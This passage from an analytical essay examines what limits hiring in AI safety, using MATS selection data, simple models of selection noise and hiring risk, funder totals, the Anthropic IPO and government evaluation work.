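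The figures also don't show how much the programmes contribute. Kidd told Haimes that MATS picks the people it can turn into research leads fastest, rather than those who would gain the most from it. Many of them might have found safety jobs anyway. The obvious test is to compare the lowest-ranked fellows with people who only just missed a place, such as the 63 on the summer waiting list. If 80% of those fellows and 65% of the waiting list were working in the field two years later, the fellowship would have added about 15 percentage points. No programme appears to have published such a comparison.

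MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026) is the closest thing to a follow-up of rejected applicants. About a quarter of summer applicants had applied before. Mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-timers, so returning applicants made up 86 of the 188 ranked people whose history is known. Nearly half of the people mentors wanted had therefore probably been rejected at least once. This makes a first rejection weak evidence that someone can't do the work, although some returning applicants had improved in the meantime, and those with little hope may not have tried again.

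Alumni credit MATS with more than training. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, analysed in MATS (2026), 32 respondents cited greater skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A stronger CV, connections and a reference mainly help employers notice and trust someone who may already have had the skills. The survey was voluntary and attracted successful alumni, who may not know why they were hired.

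### How many of the best applicants get in

Suppose, in an invented case, that 3,000 people apply for 60 places and the programme admits the 60 with the highest scores. The scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true ability, where 1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 a lottery. An applicant's score is then

S = 0.5A + 0.87E

where A is ability and E is everything else that affects the score, such as a lucky choice of question or a tired reviewer. All three are measured in standard deviations from the average and follow a bell curve. A place requires a score of about 2.05, which 2% of applicants reach.

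The 60th most able applicant has an A of 2.05. Ability contributes 1.03 to that applicant's score, so they need an E of at least 1.19 to get in, which happens 12% of the time. An applicant with an A of 3 needs an E of only 0.64 and gets in 26% of the time. The average chance for the 60 most able applicants is 17%, so about ten of them are admitted and 50 rejected.

| Correlation between score and ability | Admitted from the 60 ablest |
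|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 19 |
| 1 | 60 |

The programme would still look successful. Its fellows would average 1.2 standard deviations above the average applicant, and only about five of them would be below average. Mentors would be content and would never meet the 50 people the programme missed. The programme would need about 340 places to admit even half of the 60 most able applicants.

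A correlation of 0.5 isn't especially pessimistic. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) compared applications with mentors' later ratings, and the results correspond to correlations of about 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5 in three rounds. Each round included fewer than 70 fellows, and MATS tested its predictions on the same people it had fitted them to, which exaggerates the correlation. But the comparison covered only people MATS had admitted, who resemble one another more than applicants do, and that usually makes the correlation look weaker.

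The same difficulty affects MATS's finding about its coding test. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* (MATS, 2026) found that the test predicted who got in, with a randomly chosen successful applicant outscoring a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70 to 78% of the time. But among those admitted, scores had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings (correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02). MATS recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it. That may be right, but these correlations don't show that the test is useless for the whole applicant pool. People who got in despite a poor score presumably had other strengths, which would hide any advantage that good coders had.

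Doctoral admissions have a similar record. A study of 593 graduates of two American programmes that combine medicine with a doctorate found that nothing in their applications predicted how they performed. AI safety programmes are probably not much worse than established universities at predicting how applicants will perform.

People disagree about what the score should predict. In one online exchange, a critic said the typical MATS participant had got worse for several rounds, and that half could no longer explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. A MATS director replied that technical ability had risen and that more mentors now cared mainly about carrying out research. Mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four rounds, according to MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* (2026). An applicant among the best 60 at carrying out research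 may not be among the best 60 at understanding the risks of AI.

Employers should learn more about applicants by watching them work than by reading about them. Some employers told MATS they would like four-week trials, which could assess four or five times as many candidates as a three-month fellowship but would produce less research. In the invented case, a trial for the top 300 scorers would include 28 of the 60 most able applicants instead of ten, but someone would have to supervise all 300.

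### Doctorates, references and passports

Employers tend to raise their requirements when applicants are plentiful. Economists who studied American job adverts after the 2008 financial crisis found that employers raised education and experience requirements more where unemployment had risen more, even for the same jobs. Part of the increase came from the larger supply of job-seekers, not from changes in the work. AI safety employers with hundreds of applicants can do the same, so finding enough people who meet a requirement is no evidence that the job needs it.

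Most of the programmes in cleverhack's directory say they require neither a doctorate nor publications in machine learning. But in MATS's scoring for empirical research, research experience makes up half of the total, technical skill 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS cuts the research part by 40% if the applicant's experience is far from the mentors' topics. Applicants may have adapted, since the share of them with doctorates rose from 20% to 28% over the four rounds before summer 2026, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026).

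A publication record is some evidence of ability. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* (2026) found it the strongest predictor of whether fellows published later, although the samples were small and past papers would be expected to predict future ones. A candidate who has taken a paper from idea to publication will also probably need less supervision. The case for requiring papers is much weaker for evaluators, because their employers put engineering first and the requirement would mostly exclude good engineers.

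Personal references matter more than papers to many employers, but only if they come from someone the employer trusts. Interviewees told MATS that they discount references from professors, who say that all their students are brilliant. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* (2026) reports that in the summer round, mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those who didn't. Applicants with such a referee were 11% of the pool but 26% of those ranked.

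Such references seem to be weak predictors of how well people will do. In an earlier round, fellows who had one averaged a rating of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the rest. The reference did not improve the prediction once the reviewers' scores were included (MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* (2026)). Fellows with references from academics in AI were rated about half a point lower, though in the summer round applicants with these references were more likely to be ranked. With only 86 fellows, neither difference in ratings is reliable.

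A reference is valuable to an employer mainly because another researcher has already supervised the candidate for months and can report the result. It therefore replaces some of the supervision that employers lack. But people can get a reference only if somebody in the field has already supervised them, so an able outsider has to get through one selection process before they can get through the next. Employers suggested to MATS that every fellowship mentor provide a standard evaluation, which would make references easier to compare but wouldn't help people who never got a fellowship.

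Kidd told Haimes that moving to the Bay Area is "a no-brainer" for anyone in the United States who wants a technical safety job, although location has little to do with ability. Researchers there share opinions and unpublished results that they won't put in writing, and a newcomer can meet hundreds of them. Living nearby therefore provides some informal supervision, but this favours people who can afford the rent. Haimes, who works in the field from Colorado, objected that programmes persuade many people to care about the problem and then have no place for those who can't move. Kidd suggested that they come for a three-month fellowship and keep their contacts after returning home. MATS also accepts some remote fellows.

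Visa requirements reduce the number of applicants who can take part. Programmes can sponsor an applicant and pay the fees, as MATS and the ARENA bootcamp do, but a government can still refuse the visa. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026), which compares letters from about 20 organisations, treats people with visa, location or timing problems as a separate group because they are rejected for reasons unrelated to talent.

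Citizenship and security clearance requirements narrow the pool of applicants further for some government jobs, especially policy work in Washington. These rules protect secrets and are unrelated to research ability, so a government institute can be short of staff while able foreigners look for work. American defence laboratories were short of staff when they couldn't find enough engineers with citizenship. Public employers that also pay less than AI labs have to choose from the applicants who remain.

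Programmes do little to direct good applicants they can't take to other opportunities. Almost every rejection letter in the comparison told the applicant to try again next time, and nearly half recommended BlueDot Impact, whose introductory courses many applicants had already taken. A few programmes did better, such as the training programme ML4Good, which has seven versions of its letter, including one that invites overqualified applicants to teach. According to the same comparison, work has begun on a shared database of rejected candidates, which could help some of the people on waiting lists find positions if employers trust one another's judgement.

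### Hundreds of applicants and hardly anyone suitable

Qualified applicants are scarcer for operations and programme jobs than for research jobs. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (2026) reports that research jobs often attract dozens of qualified applicants. A generalist job, such as programme manager or chief of staff, attracts hundreds of applicants, but often no more than five of them meet the core requirements of commitment to the mission, knowledge of the field and general competence.

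The post blames training. About 20 research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows this year, and seven programmes for everyone else will produce about 300. The post also says that a few thousand people work as researchers and a few hundred as generalists, so both groups have roughly the same number of trainees for each person already working. But the 300 include journalists, company founders and people heading for political jobs. The post estimates that only five to ten generalists a year go from these programmes into jobs building up the field itself.

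Kairos and Constellation, the organisations behind the post, were using it to launch a residency for 15 to 30 generalists, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. The evidence in *AI safety is maturing* (2026), which is based on eight employers' accounts, is more mixed. Most of them filled these jobs through people they knew. Open adverts brought few suitable candidates, and AI-written applications had made it harder to see who could think clearly. One small research organisation, which had just found someone through a referral, said it had no great difficulty.

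Several of the employers also admitted that they wanted experienced people, and that hiring managers who had spent their careers in AI safety found it hard to judge a background in consulting, government or industry. One reader was surprised to hear of a shortage. He runs a career bootcamp with many accomplished professionals who want to move into the field, and he asked for an introduction to the employers.

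Whether these professionals could do the jobs depends largely on how long it takes to learn about AI safety. Several employers thought a competent senior manager could learn enough in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to develop. If so, requiring knowledge of the field in advance rules out good candidates for lacking something the employer could teach them within a month or two. A sceptic who had run a small AI safety group replied that teaching them would take a lot of individual mentoring, and that people who think they have understood the field's disagreements from a summary usually haven't. A programme manager who chooses mentors or projects probably needs that understanding, though an accountant doesn't.

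A hiring manager in another discussion made a stronger case for insiders. He would choose a former fellow who had become a research manager over an experienced manager with a business degree, because he could teach someone management but not technical judgement. But he also said that his team might easily have passed over two or three of its own good hires if the person reading their CVs hadn't recognised what made them stand out. He came close to admitting that the third explanation, failed selection, applies to his own organisation.

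### Why employers would rather miss someone good

Employers told MATS that they can't risk hiring mistakes while supervisors are so scarce, which is a reasonable concern. In a group of nine, one bad hire can take up much of a research lead's week and hold back everyone who depends on the work. If the group turns away a good applicant, it loses only what that person might have contributed.

With invented numbers, suppose a good hire is worth $200,000 a year more than they cost, and a bad one loses the group $600,000 in salary, supervision and spoiled work. The group gains on average only if the chance p that the candidate is good satisfies

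200p > 600(1 − p)

so p must be above 75%. A careful employer will then reject 100 people who each have a 70% chance of being good, and about 70 of those rejections will be mistakes. The employer has still made the right decision in every case.

However, this may hurt the field as a whole, because the employer doesn't bear the loss when a rejected applicant gives up and works on something else. The most promising remedy is to reduce the loss from a bad hire, for example by starting with a paid trial. If a trial cut that loss to $50,000, the group could take anyone with more than a 20% chance of being good. Trials are hard on people who would have to leave a secure job or whose visa depends on one, so recent graduates would benefit most.

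The employers' argument is weaker for large labs, which can absorb a bad hire, and for fellowships, which end after a few months. A fellowship that admits the wrong person loses only a stipend and some of a mentor's time. It could reserve a few places for applicants with conflicting scores, or choose by lottery among those near the cut-off, and then track both those it admits and those it rejects. The results would show how many of the people the field rejects could have done the work.

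## Evidence from money: who funds posts, and what new funding should change

Trying out more applicants costs money, and donors now give AI safety far more than they did a year ago. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers 13 funders that together gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. If trained people have been out of work mainly because too few posts were funded, employers should soon be hiring them in large numbers.

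### Who pays for AI safety

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff (FTE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | 18 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | 10 |
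| Seven others | $32 million | $138 million | 11 |

The totals are rough. Manifund, itself one of the smaller funders, had to guess some of the figures, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives to another. The list also leaves out governments and the labs' own spending.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million.

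Spending will rise more slowly than these commitments, because many of the new grants cover several years. One gives Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, $68 million over three years. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists $22.7 million of general support for October 2026, which looks like the first year's share.

Coefficient Giving provided 72% of the 2025 total and expects to provide 54% of the 2026 total. The other funders are less independent of it than the table suggests. For example, Moskovitz is also paying $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round this year. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, and that a little over $200 million of this came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife. If Coefficient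 Giving's AI grants have a similar mix, nearly half of this year's money for AI safety comes from the couple.

No frontier lab appears to publish what it spends on safety. In early 2026, the columnist counted about 373 safety staff at four labs. If each costs $1 million to $2 million a year in salary and shares, the labs spend roughly $370 million to $750 million a year on them, about as much as all 13 funders gave in 2025. Computing could easily add as much again.

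### The case that the field was underfunded

Before most of this growth, Coefficient Giving tried to persuade other donors to join it. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) compares AI safety with climate change, which received $9 billion to $15 billion from philanthropists in 2023, or about 20 times as much. The same climate figure is only five to eight times what funders expect to give AI safety in 2026. The comparison is an argument based on need, and it doesn't show how many people could do useful work if someone paid them.

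Its argument about the mix of donors is more relevant to hiring. Many of the best grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. Suppose a policy group will let Good Ventures pay at most half of its budget and has raised $1 million elsewhere. It can then spend only $2 million, even if Good Ventures would give it $3 million. The group can't fund some posts that Good Ventures is willing to pay for, and each extra dollar from another donor would let it accept another dollar from Good Ventures.

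Good Ventures also declines some grants that Coefficient Giving's staff think are outstanding, such as grants to certain conservative groups working on AI policy. The staff also admit to mistakes that a second large funder might have corrected, including being slow to see that better AI models had made technical safety research more productive. For these reasons, they estimate that they can usually offer outside donors grants that do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' own next grant. The estimate comes from an organisation that was recruiting donors, but the reasons for it are plausible. They imply only that particular groups were short of acceptable money, not that the whole field was.

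A research group can sometimes solve the problem by finding several donors at once. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI did so in 2025, with commitments from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others.

### Paying to find the best researchers

In an online exchange about AI safety careers, one person argued that the field lacks people, since ten times as many researchers as good as the current top 20 would make a huge difference. Another replied that the underlying shortage is of money, because nobody knows in advance who the top 20 will be. Researchers may need five or even ten years to show they are that good, while funders usually support newcomers for one or two. With more money, funders could support many more people for longer and see who excels.

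In a hypothetical case, one newcomer in 20 will become a top researcher, and each newcomer costs $200,000 a year. Supporting 20 newcomers for five years costs $20 million and finds one top researcher. Supporting them for two years costs $8 million, but if only 30% of future top researchers stand out by then, a funder that always stops after two years pays about $27 million for each one it finds. The shorter period is cheaper per top researcher only if more than 40% stand out in time. The funder could instead drop the half who are clearly unsuited after two years and support the rest for three more. That would cost $14 million per top researcher, provided that no future top researchers were dropped.

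So money can pay for a better search, but the calculation leaves out supervision. With three juniors per research lead, as in the earlier example, 20 newcomers would need almost seven leads, and a donor can't quickly add seven more. Short-term mentors are less scarce, so the first few months of a trial could expand more easily than the next four years.

Someone else in the exchange objected to describing the field in terms of limits at all. They argued that a factory can produce only as fast as its slowest machine, but in AI safety more money and more people would each get more work done. Funders can also move money between training and research until an extra dollar does about as much good in either. This is a fair objection to calling a field "talent-constrained", but funders can equalize these returns only where they can buy what is missing. If they can't hire experienced leads this year,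 an extra lead may be worth far more than the salary.

Relatively little of the new money supports the long individual trials that the second person wanted. Three funders that make mostly small grants, BlueDot Impact, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund, together expect to give $23 million in 2026, about 1% of the total. If they spent it all on newcomers at $100,000 each, they could support 230 people for a year. Coefficient Giving also pays for fellowships, but most last only months. Newcomers can therefore be short of funding in a year when established groups have plenty.

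### Fifty people or twenty-five

An employer with a fixed grant has to choose between hiring more people and paying people more. Counting salaries alone, $10 million a year pays 50 people at $200,000 or 25 at $400,000. The smaller group does more good only if its members are, on average, more than twice as productive.

Besides a salary, however, each researcher needs computing, an office and support staff, which cost about the same whatever the salary. The table shows how much more productive each better-paid researcher must be to justify the higher salary.

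| Other costs per person | People at $200,000 | People at $400,000 | Productivity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50 | 25 | 2 times |
| $100,000 | 33 | 20 | 1.7 times |
| $200,000 | 25 | 17 | 1.5 times |
| $600,000 | 12 or 13 | 10 | 1.25 times |

High pay therefore makes most sense where research uses a lot of expensive computing. It also makes sense if the group's leads can supervise only 25 people, or if existing staff would otherwise leave for a lab.

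The raise is a poor use of money when most of the people who get it would have worked for less. Suppose 15 of the 25 would have come for $200,000 and only ten needed $400,000. Employing the 15 alone would have cost $3 million, so adding the other ten cost $7 million, or $700,000 each. For that $7 million, the group could have hired 35 more people at the lower salary. An employer might still prefer the ten if they were research leads, because each could supervise several of the juniors whom other groups can't take on.

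Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, now encourages its strongest grantees to ask for funding for higher salaries "to compete for top talent", as well as for more computing. A fixed budget alone therefore no longer explains low pay at the nonprofits it supports, though it can still explain low pay at groups without such a donor.

### A shortage of people to give the money away

Before a donor's money can fund a new post, a grantmaker has to find the project, check it and persuade someone senior to pay for it. A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker guessed in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worldwide do this work for AI safety. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. Manifund's total of 140 staff is higher mainly because it includes operations, communications and management. If his estimate is right, each grantmaker is responsible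 for $31 million to $62 million of this year's expected giving.

The former grantmaker often saw proposals that might have deserved funding rejected or left waiting because nobody had time to study them. He was encouraging readers to become grantmakers and was about to join another funder, so he had some reason to stress the problem. But Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants when Coefficient Giving was still Open Philanthropy, had already written that difficulty hiring grantmakers had held those grants back. He added that when his colleagues looked for projects they had missed, they found surprisingly few excellent ones that were ready to start. More grantmakers would have helped with reviewing proposals, but producing more excellent projects required founders and research leads.

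Coefficient Giving says staff time is still its main constraint. It has responded partly by using less staff time per dollar granted. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a mathematician's new institute 12 days after the first conversation. Its grants have also grown, from an average of $1.8 million in 2025 to $3.3 million in the part of 2026 that its public database covers so far. The database omits its largest grant, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution.

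Larger grants distribute money quickly, but they favour groups that already have staff and a reputation. Checking a stranger's request for $200,000 may take as long as checking a known group's request for $5 million, so a busy grantmaker will tend to choose the known group. That could leave newcomers without posts while well-known employers have money but can't find enough suitable people to hire.

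Other funders rely on part-time help. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used 12 recommenders in its 2026 main round and lets about 40 people approve quick grants from budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each. Lightcone Commons, a new fund with two staff, expects its 15 part-time evaluators to distribute about $45 million in a first round. This seems to make scarce expertise go further. However, the head of the organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant process admitted that it had caused confusion and delays this year, and that some applications its evaluators had recommended did not go forward.

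A shortage of grantmakers should also show up in job adverts. On 15 October, about a month after saying it was "hiring aggressively", Coefficient Giving had no open roles on its careers page. It was accepting expressions of interest and may have been recruiting privately, as many AI safety employers do. Or it may want only a few very experienced people. Such people could often lead research instead, so hiring one as a grantmaker can leave the field with one fewer research lead.

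### What the Anthropic flotation could test

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at $83 each. At that price, the 80% of their equity that its seven founders have promised to give away was worth $112 billion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). This sum is about 60 times what the 13 funders expect to give AI safety this year.

Very little of this money is promised to AI safety. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that, according to the company's share filing, the pledges are voluntary and revocable, with no fixed recipients or timing. If the founders gave away $112 billion evenly over ten years and 1% went to AI safety, that would add $112 million a year, only 6% on top of what the field expects from its main funders in 2026. If 10% went to AI safety, the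 increase would be 60%. Charities working on global health and animal welfare are hoping for the same money.

The value of the pledge also changes with the share price. Sataua put it at $79 billion in October, using the price from Anthropic's last private funding round. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading but had fallen to $88.30 by 20 November, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

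Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $50 billion at the October price, into a public benefit fund. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Bradley Olson (2026) reports that the company named AI's effects on the labour market as one possible use. Anthropic said that much of its public-benefit work, including safety research, would continue inside the company. The fund may therefore create few posts for safety researchers elsewhere.

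Anthropic's 5,300 employees may matter more to small groups, because the company matches their gifts of shares and about half take part in donation matching. But many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Lock-up agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, of which holders can sell about 1.3 billion in four stages between 15 December and 2 February, and another 1.7 billion soon after the company reports its 2026 results. Grantmakers then need time to choose projects and employers to hire, so the effect on headcounts is unlikely to be clear before late 2027.

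The new funding could be much larger than Anthropic's share of it. Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, though Stan (2026) notes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this projection depends on OpenAI going public as well. If a substantial amount reaches AI safety, the four explanations predict different results.

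| Explanation | Pay | Headcount | Vacancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few able people | Rises at most employers, especially for research leads | Grows little faster than before, with new groups hiring from old ones | Increase, because funded posts stay empty |
| Pay too low | Rises at nonprofits until it is closer to the labs' | Grows as people arrive from capabilities work and other industries | Fall where pay has risen and persist where rules cap it |
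| Training or selection fails | Changes little | Grows mainly at employers that change their tests or train recruits | Increase while able applicants are still looking for work |
| Too few funded posts | Changes little | Grows fast, mostly with recent fellows and people employers once rejected | Increase briefly, then employers fill them within weeks |

The test has partly begun, since funders have already tripled their commitments. Technical staff grew by 21 to 40% a year before 2026. If they have grown at the same rate this year, the money committed per person has more than doubled. Pay at METR has risen, and METR says it could raise more money than it can use on suitable hires. Coefficient Giving also reports more promising projects than people to work on them. This evidence suggests that experienced people are harder to find than money, but it comes from the best-known employer and the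 largest donor. A small group that grantmakers haven't noticed could find money harder to get than experienced people.

Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, so the $160 million grant has moved a senior researcher from one safety employer to another. If Resolution fills its other posts the same way, the grant will have added little to the field's total staff, but the field will have grown if Resolution hires from universities, capabilities teams and recent fellowships, and the institute finds a good successor to Irving.

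Flotations are an imperfect test of whether a lack of funded posts limits hiring, because they bring in money for posts and also let some lab employees afford a nonprofit salary. Headcounts could therefore jump in 2027 even if a lack of funded posts was never the problem. Recording where each new hire came from would help separate the two effects, as would comparing groups that accept donations from lab employees with groups that don't. METR refuses such donations, and the Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their staff, so the groups most careful about their independence will get the least direct help from the new wealth.

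### Posts that laws create

Governments also create demand for evaluators, and this demand doesn't depend on donors because regulators need tests whether or not donors like the project. The EU AI Office has had the power to enforce the EU's rules on the most capable models since 2 August 2026. In June President Trump ordered the US government to test frontier models for cyber capabilities before release, with up to 30 days of early access. If the labs release 20 such models a year and each keeps one team busy for 30 days, that is work for fewer than two teams on average. But releases tend to come in bunches, so the government might need three or four.

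But a duty to test doesn't provide the money to pay testers. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes the American and British institutes and the EU AI Office as small teams that need outside experts to carry out even their basic duties. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, therefore paid for some of that help. To support the EU AI Office, it gave FAR.AI $500,000 to develop tests of whether models manipulate people, and Apart Research $200,000 for a six-month team doing similar work. At METR's salaries, $700,000 would employ about two people for a year. When philanthropists have to fund a regulator's work on this scale, the obstacle is at least partly a lack of public money.

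Britain has instead pooled public and private funds. The Alignment Project, run by its AI Security Institute, has more than £27 million for research, including contributions from charities and from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The money creates research posts outside the institute, but it can't raise the institute's pay scales. Founders Pledge warns that political support for the institute has weakened, and has paid a think tank to help defend the institute. A government can close posts faster than researchers can retrain, as American physicists found around 1970.

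The proposed American audits could create steadier jobs if companies had to pay for them, as they do for financial audits. Auditors could then raise fees and salaries when they ran short of staff, without asking a donor for money. The Massachusetts bill would mean about four reviews a year for each company. If it covered ten companies and each review took five people six weeks, the auditors would need about 27 full-time staff. That is a tiny number for accountancy, but more than a quarter of the roughly 100 technical staff whom dedicated evaluators employed in 2025. If several states passed such laws with different rules, auditors could need several times as many people within a year or two, which is much less time than a newcomer needs to learn to lead a review.
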